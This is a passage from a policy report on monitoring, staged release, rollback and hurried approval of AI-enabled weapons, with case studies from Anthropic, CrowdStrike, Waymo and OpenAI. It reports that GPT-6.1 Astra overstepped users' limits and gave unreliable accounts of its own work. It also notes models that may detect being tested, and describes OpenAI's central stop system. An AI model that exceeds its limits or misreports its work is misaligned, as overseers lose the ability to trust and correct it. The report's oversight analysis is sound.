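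The directive doesn't specify how large a change should trigger an alarm, how often anyone should check, or how many cases need a known answer. It also doesn't explicitly require programmes to measure the error rate in service. A programme could argue that it complies by counting launches each month, even though a rise in that count could mean either a heavier attack or a worse model. Memorandum 11 comes a little closer by requiring AI systems in national security to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action.

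Staff shortages may limit how well the Pentagon monitors fielded systems. According to GAO, monitoring is one of the tasks of the department's Responsible AI Division, and the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that only three of the division's ten posts were filled that month, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. A council where different parts of the department share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

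The armed services and agencies do most of this work themselves, so the shortage doesn't prove that their weapons go unmonitored. But the monitoring is still needed. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials in GAO's survey had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

### Language models that changed in service

Commercial language models offer some of the best public evidence that a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4's answers about prime numbers provided an early example, and later cases are better documented.

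Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer documents. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Users reported a decline, but the company's evaluations didn't capture it, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

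In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, about its programming tool Claude Code. It attributed the tool's worse performance to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. Because these changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline. When engineers ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction.

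Neither case is field drift in the strict sense, because the company had changed something around the model. But a customer who recorded only the model's name could not have known this. Outsiders can still detect such changes by comparing outputs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the original weights. Eleven gave measurably different answers, possibly because of compression or different settings.

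An intelligence unit can use the same approach for an analyst's tool that runs on an outside company's computers. Every night, the unit can send the tool the same few hundred questions with known answers and feed the results into a CUSUM test. The questions should look like ordinary work so that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

### What makes war harder

The truth about a strike is often unknown. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from particular areas and may not represent the whole campaign, but a gap that large means an official error rate can be badly wrong even when nobody falsifies it. Even a strike on a fixed building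 can need a formal investigation. The Pentagon announced one in 2026 after a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

To count false declarations, the counter-drone system's makers need to investigate only the objects that the system declares hostile. If investigators establish the truth about every one of these, the delay in detecting a doubling of the false-declaration rate falls from 26,000 objects back to about 1,300. Where they can't investigate every declaration, they should choose cases at random. Otherwise they will mostly examine debris that fell close to the runway, and miss mistakes made further away. To find hostile drones that the system missed, they still need a random sample of the objects it ignored.

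Opponents also change their behaviour on purpose. They can change it too slowly to trigger an alarm, or send so many odd-looking decoys that the crew tires of input alarms and switches them off. Comparing recent data with a fixed early period makes gradual changes harder to hide. The base can also have its own team fly captured or copied drones with new tactics every month, which gives testers data with known answers about threats before the enemy has used them widely. Damage reports and microphones can reveal attackers that radar and cameras missed.

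Communication links fail most often when the data matter most. Suppose that in one month the system falsely declares 1% of non-hostile objects hostile on 20 quiet nights and 4% on 10 nights of jamming, with 2,000 such objects each night. The true rate for the month is 2%. If the jamming also stops the logs from reaching the analysts, they will calculate a rate of 1% and conclude that nothing has changed. Each system therefore needs its own recorder. Commanders left the Patriot's recorder switched off, so engineers should test the recorder together with the weapon to remove any reason for doing that. Log entries should be numbered so that gaps are obvious. Analysts should report missing nights separately, and if a base's logs stop arriving, someone should go there to copy the recorder.

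Operators' corrections are an unreliable record of the system's mistakes. Operators see only the objects that the system declares hostile, and they sometimes stop correct launches or allow wrong ones. Their corrections can also suggest that the system has improved when it has gotten worse. Suppose the system at first makes 100 false declarations, and operators stop 90 of the resulting launches. Later it makes 220 false declarations among the same number of objects, but operators have become careless and stop only 40% of the resulting launches, or 88. The number of corrections has fallen slightly, although false declarations have more than doubled.

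Someone who doesn't know what the operator decided should therefore review a random sample of recordings, including launches that the operator allowed. Airports measure attention directly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that it was a test. The air base could insert recordings of light aircraft into the operator's display in the same way. The run-time monitor would block any launch at them, because the radar would show nothing there. The tests should stop as soon as real drones approach, since each test takes several seconds of the operator's attention.

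## Releasing, withdrawing and hurrying a change

A new version can pass every test and review and still fail at a base because of something no recording contained. Engineers limit the damage by releasing the version in stages, so that a fault reaches only a few units at first. This takes time, and a commander whose base was just attacked may not want to wait.

### Releasing in stages

The usual first stage is shadow mode, in which the new version runs beside the old one on live data. The computer records the new version's decisions but acts only on the old version's. Suppose one base runs a retrained counter-drone model this way for 14 days, while 28,000 non-hostile objects pass. If the two versions are equally good and share 60% of their mistakes, they will disagree about roughly 220 of these objects. To compare the versions, investigators need to identify only the objects they disagree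 about, which is about 16 a day. A run this long will usually reveal a rise in false declarations from 1.0% to 1.15%.

Shadow mode suits a weapon well, since the new version can't launch anything. It needs spare computing power, because two models on one processor may slow each other down. Shadow mode also can't show how operators or the enemy will react to the new version. If the old version shoots down a drone two kilometres out, nobody learns how the new one would have scored the rest of the drone's flight.

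The makers then install the new version at two of the forty bases, preferably in different surroundings. A company that sends a phone app to 1% of its users can learn within hours whether it crashes, but a weapon may go unused for weeks. If enemy drones attack each base once every 50 days on average, there is a 57% chance that they attack neither of the two bases in two weeks. The most frequently attacked base would produce evidence soonest, but a bad version would also do the most harm there. At quiet bases, the makers can get some of the evidence by flying copies of enemy drones.

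Before installation, the board writes down what will stop the release. The two bases together see 4,000 non-hostile objects a day, so at the old rate of 1.0% the system should make about 40 false declarations a day. The board might order a return to the old version if the daily count passes 60, which would happen by chance on about one day in 800 if the rate hadn't changed. If the rate had doubled, the count would almost certainly pass 60 on the first day. A launch at a crewed aircraft would stop the release immediately. Each crew should be able to return to the old version without asking permission or proving that the software is at fault. If nothing has stopped the release after two weeks, the makers extend it to ten bases and later to all forty.

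These rules catch sudden faults but almost never catch drift. A rise of 0.05 percentage points would add only two false declarations a day to the expected 40. To look for drift, the makers can run the first approved version in shadow mode at a couple of bases all year, where nobody's safety depends on it. They can then measure how far the current version's results on live objects differ from the old version's.

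### Going back to the old version

Airlines recently returned thousands of Airbus aircraft to an earlier software version. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer with a recent software version. On November 28, Airbus and EASA told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft before their next ordinary flights. For most of them, mechanics reinstalled the previous version, which took a few hours. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction. The airlines could revert because they knew which computer and software version each aircraft had, and because the previous version did not have the same weakness.

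With a weapon, the previous version often has a known weakness. If the makers updated the counter-drone system because slow, wavering drones were getting through, restoring the old version lets them through again, and the enemy may be waiting for that. The crew can instead keep the new version but approve each launch itself, which makes the system semi-autonomous for the time being. It can also reduce the launch zone in the run-time monitor from 3 kilometres to 2. Both options protect bystanders from a faulty model, but they weaken the defence against a large attack.

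The old version also has to work with whatever has changed around it. If the target library has gained ten entries and the camera has new firmware, nobody has tested the old model with them. Testers should therefore check that the system can return to the old version as part of every release, and crews should practise doing so.

### An update that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike released its code in stages but not its data. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. Customers could set their computers to stay one or two code versions behind the latest, but this setting did not apply to the small data files that described new methods of attack. CrowdStrike sent those files to everyone at once because attackers change their methods quickly.

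At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of this kind. According to the company's root cause analysis, published that August, the file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had allowed anything in the 21st position, so the program had never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value there, and the program crashed when it read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's software for checking such files before release was also written for 21 values, and it passed the file.

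CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a representative 1% of customers and waited two hours, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers. The company has since introduced staged release for data files.

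Target libraries closely resemble these files. An intelligence officer who discovers that the enemy has armed a new drone will want every base to have the new entry that night. But an entry can change what the weapon attacks as much as a patch can, so it needs the same stages as code, even if each lasts an hour instead of two weeks. The weapon's computer should also keep the last working version and return to it automatically after a failed start, since headquarters can't repair a computer that no longer communicates.

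### Waymo's release criteria and recalls

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describe twelve criteria for approving a software release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). They include the predicted risk of collisions, obedience to traffic rules, danger to pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the cars hold up other traffic. The paper gives no numerical limits, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are. Waymo's recall filings give a better idea of how releases turn out. (In the United States, a software recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars often stay in service.)

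According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The release did not change the function that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, but the new predictions made that function dangerous. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

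Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and found the first known case through monitoring on September 22, so the earlier, smaller deployments had apparently not revealed the problem. The company decided on an urgent fix on October 30 and had installed it in all 3,067 cars by November 17. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations.

On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the urgent fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that every car had it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Because a hurried fix may not be enough, it needs its own stop conditions, and someone has to keep counting how often the original fault occurs after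 the fix is installed.

Waymo's fastest response to a fault was to restrict where its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20, 2026, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 cars away from places with a high risk of such flooding. In a letter, NHTSA listed this as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file a description of the final one. Weapon programmes could adopt the same requirement so that temporary restrictions don't end up replacing repairs.

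Restrictions were less successful on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then began installing new software on June 16 and resuming freeway service on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 more cars have entered closed lanes since October 1. Three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating conditions to avoid such closures. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway service nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,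 manual traffic control*. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

A small first group would probably not have caught this fault. Eleven events among about 4,500 cars in six weeks is about one per 17,000 days of operation by a single car. A trial of 100 cars for two weeks would have had about an 8% chance of producing one. When a fault is this rare, engineers have to recreate the situation, by placing cones on a test track or, for the counter-drone system, by flying a light aircraft past it while its interceptors are locked.

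### OpenAI's stages and central stop

AI companies have begun to use formal release stages too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research on isolated computers, use by employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because that is when it knows least about how the model behaves.

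In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there is always a trade-off. A single overall score might have hidden this one, because the gain and the loss arose in the same kind of work. OpenAI had a separate standard for staying within limits, so the gain could not make up for the loss.

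OpenAI also has a central way to stop a model that is already running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, called Control Room. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number with Control Room before it produces more output. The software starts refusing requests at most 35 seconds after an order to stop the job. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. OpenAI put the check in the shared software that runs the models because researchers change the code of individual jobs too often for that code to hold a critical safeguard. Engineers keep a run-time monitor separate from a learned component for much the same reason.

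A weapon's stop could be in the same place as this one, but it would have to act faster and respond differently to a breakdown. An interceptor flying at 50 metres per second covers 1,750 metres in 35 seconds, more than half the distance to the edge of the launch zone. If every base stopped working whenever it lost contact with headquarters, an enemy could disarm all forty by jamming the links. Each base in the counter-drone system needs a stop button that works immediately. When a link is lost, relying on the commander's 12-hour launch permission is slower but safer than stopping the base at once, because the base can keep defending itself for some hours and the local commander can renew the permission.

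### Threats that change within weeks

The best-known evidence for faster approval comes from the war in Ukraine. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, testified to Congress about Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. He said that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt estimated that a new weapon has about two weeks of peak effectiveness before countermeasures appear.

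Drone makers work at a similar pace. Ukrainian makers and soldiers describe changing radio frequencies, antennas and guidance software every few weeks, although these figures are mostly their own estimates, not measurements. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that Ukrainian developers favour small models, trained on small datasets, that they can retrain quickly. The fastest well-known update was to a communications system, SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. In 2022 SpaceX changed the network's software within about a day of reports of Russian jamming, according to Dave Tremper, a Pentagon electronic warfare official who wanted the military to be able to do the same.

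Most of these updates deal with jamming and navigation. If one fails, the drone usually crashes or misses, and its operators find out the same day. If an update changes which objects a weapon classifies as hostile, a failure can lead the weapon to kill the wrong people, perhaps without anyone finding out. Ukraine's experience is therefore a strong argument for updating radios in days, but a weaker one for updating target recognition that fast.

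A rough calculation for the counter-drone system shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose the enemy sends five drones a night, and an update would cut the share that gets through from 30% to 10%. If approval takes three weeks, 21 more drones reach the base. Suppose also that without a proper review, nobody would notice that the update triples the rate of mistakes with light aircraft, from 0.6% to 1.8%. If 20 light aircraft pass each day and operators stop 90% of wrong launches, hurrying adds, on average, about half a launch at a light aircraft over the same three weeks. A conscientious commander could decide either way, and could also ask for the airspace to be closed to light aircraft, which would remove most of the risk to them without changing the software.

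Hurried approval also moves some testing from the range to the battlefield. The Pentagon has partly adopted this as a method. According to MeriTalk, an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme for autonomous weapons, lists combat performance, along with exercises and competitions, as evidence for deciding which systems to expand and which to cut. Combat reveals faults that no range can reproduce, but the people who live near the fighting have not agreed to take part in a test. Testers who can't reliably count wrongful attacks will also learn mostly whether the weapon hits what it aims at.

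### American rules for faster approval

There are three main ways to hurry an approval. An emergency approval postpones some checks, a time-limited approval expires unless someone renews it, and a waiver removes a requirement. The first two work best together, because the expiry date gives people a reason to finish the postponed checks.

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, signed on September 28, 2026, uses the first two. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that crews can use a system while others finish the longer-term paperwork. If an official doesn't respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences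 against small drones.

The memorandum also tries to avoid duplicated work. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the task force will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This is sensible, since bases should not each have to analyse the same interceptor. But officials must also use test results from other units to speed up approvals, and those results may not apply everywhere. In the earlier example, the same software had a false-declaration rate of 1.0% in the desert and 2.1% on the coast.

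According to an official release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, once a system has passed a weapons safety review, the services may review it again in the same configuration and use only if a material change has created a new risk. Read strictly, this should not block a review of a retrained model, because new weights make a new configuration. But someone will probably argue that monthly retraining leaves the system essentially the same. The reviewers would then have to show that retraining created a new risk before doing the review that might find one. A programme can avoid this argument by agreeing beforehand which measured results count as a material change.

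The ten-day limit on legal reviews applies only "generally", so some reviews may take longer. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when crews may use counter-drone weapons, and it doesn't authorise anyone to break the law.

The corrected copy of November 5 changed little of this. Vincent reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel, including a line about that lawyer's office helping to coordinate a review before fielding. Components now send their completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The instruction to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" may have more effect. It corrects a bias toward delay, because reviewers who delay a useful weapon are rarely blamed for the attacks it would have stopped. But it could create the opposite bias if officials have to sign an explanation to the task force when they refuse a weapon but not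 when they approve one. It would be fairest for them to sign for the risk in both cases, as MIL-STD-882E already requires of those who accept a known hazard.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange deliveries so that troops can have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, notes that officials must report deployment speed every month for the strategy's leading projects. The 30-day deadline applies to general models from companies such as OpenAI, so it affects the analyst's tool more than the counter-drone classifier.

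Thirty days is enough for a limited comparison. If installation takes ten days and analysts can check 200 of the new model's answers a day for the remaining 20, they will have 4,000 answers. That is enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, but noticing a rise to 1.1% would take 56,000. If a new model arrives every two months, the error rate could rise by a tenth of a percentage point each time without the unit noticing. The Department of War considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That may be true for a tool that summarises maintenance records, but it is much less obvious for one that recommends targets.

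The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could arguably waive parts of it, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive. The board could not waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes.

Directive 3000.09 allows the officials responsible for senior review to ask the deputy defense secretary to waive it in cases of "urgent military need", but the legal review must still take place. Keeping the legal review is a useful safeguard, but the waiver has no expiry date, and nobody has to carry out the skipped review once the emergency is over. A weapon that entered service during a crisis could therefore remain in use for years without senior review.

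### What can be ready before an emergency

Much of the delay in approving an update comes from work that doesn't depend on the update. The board can agree in advance on limits for each type of mistake. Engineers can set up the regression tests to start automatically, and the laboratory can keep its sealed test set ready. A safety engineer, a machine-learning engineer and a lawyer can take turns on call, each with a deputy. Commanders can decide which restrictions they would accept during an emergency, such as a smaller launch zone. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud attack there, so the delivery route also needs a rehearsal.

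Other work can't start until the threat appears. Nobody can record a drone that the enemy has not flown yet, or find out which harmless objects resemble it. Reviewers can't examine the pictures a new model gets wrong before the model exists. A test of 100 hours of continuous running also can't be shortened. If testers have run the emergency version for only 18 hours without a break, they should tell the crew to restart it at least every 18 hours until they have finished a longer test.

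### A 72-hour update of the counter-drone system

The enemy starts using a white foam glider that approaches the air base with its motor off. Over two nights nine arrive and seven get through, because the model gives them much the same scores as gulls. The commander asks for an urgent update. The cameras and radar have made 60 recordings of the nine flights. The makers train on the recordings from five flights and keep the 25 from the other four for testing, so that the model can't pass by memorising the flights it trained on.

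| Hours | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Air traffic controllers close the nearby airspace to light aircraft. A second person joins the operator at the camera. | Some protection before any software changes |
| 6–24 | The makers retrain the model and record the data and settings. The base's own team repairs a crashed glider for test flights. | One candidate version |
| 24–36 | Computers run the regression tests on both versions. The team flies the repaired glider 20 times. | The new version recognises 21 of the 25 recordings and 17 of the 20 flights, while the old one recognises 5 and 4. False declarations rise from 1.05% to 1.15%. |
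| 36–48 | Reviewers look at every disagreement between the versions. The lawyer checks the conditions of the legal opinion. | Most new mistakes are gulls at dusk. Four of the 500 light aircraft are wrong, within the limit of five. |
| 48–66 | The new version runs in shadow mode at this base and one other. | 3,000 non-hostile objects and no new kind of mistake |
| 66–72 | The official who approved the system signs a 30-day approval. The crew installs the new version and practises going back. | In use at one base |

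Nine flights are too few to establish whether the new version will catch 70% or 90% of the gliders, but it clearly catches far more than the old one, which is good enough for this purpose. The false-declaration rate is close to the 1.2% ceiling, so the approval comes with restrictions. The airspace stays closed to light aircraft, an operator has to approve each launch at dusk, and the crew restarts the computer every 18 hours. Another base can use the update only if the same gliders appear there and its crew accepts the same restrictions.

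Within 30 days, the makers and reviewers have to finish what they postponed:

- Testers run the system continuously for at least a week.
- Safety engineers complete the change impact analysis and reopen the hazard assessment, paying particular attention to gulls and to anything else that glides.
- The laboratory tests the version on fresh recordings from several bases, and compares it with the first approved version as well as the one it replaced.
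- Investigators establish what the system launched at, and review a random sample of the objects it ignored.
- The lawyer confirms or revises the legal opinion using the results from the field.

The board then approves the version for ordinary use, replaces it with a better one or withdraws it.

The emergency approval ends at once, even within the 30 days, if there is a launch at a crewed aircraft or the false-declaration rate exceeds the ceiling. It also ends if the base's logs stop reaching the reviewers for more than three days, or if no glider has appeared for two weeks, since the gliders were the reason for accepting the extra risk. If the gliders have stopped coming, the crew goes back to the old version. Otherwise, the crew keeps the new version but has to approve every launch until the board decides.

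The official can extend the approval once, for another 30 days, after reading a list of the unfinished checks. Any further extension needs a more senior official's approval, because otherwise a busy programme could renew every month and never finish the review. Until the emergency version has passed the full review, testers compare new versions, including the next monthly retraining, with the last version that passed, and any loss the emergency version has caused counts against the lifetime budget.
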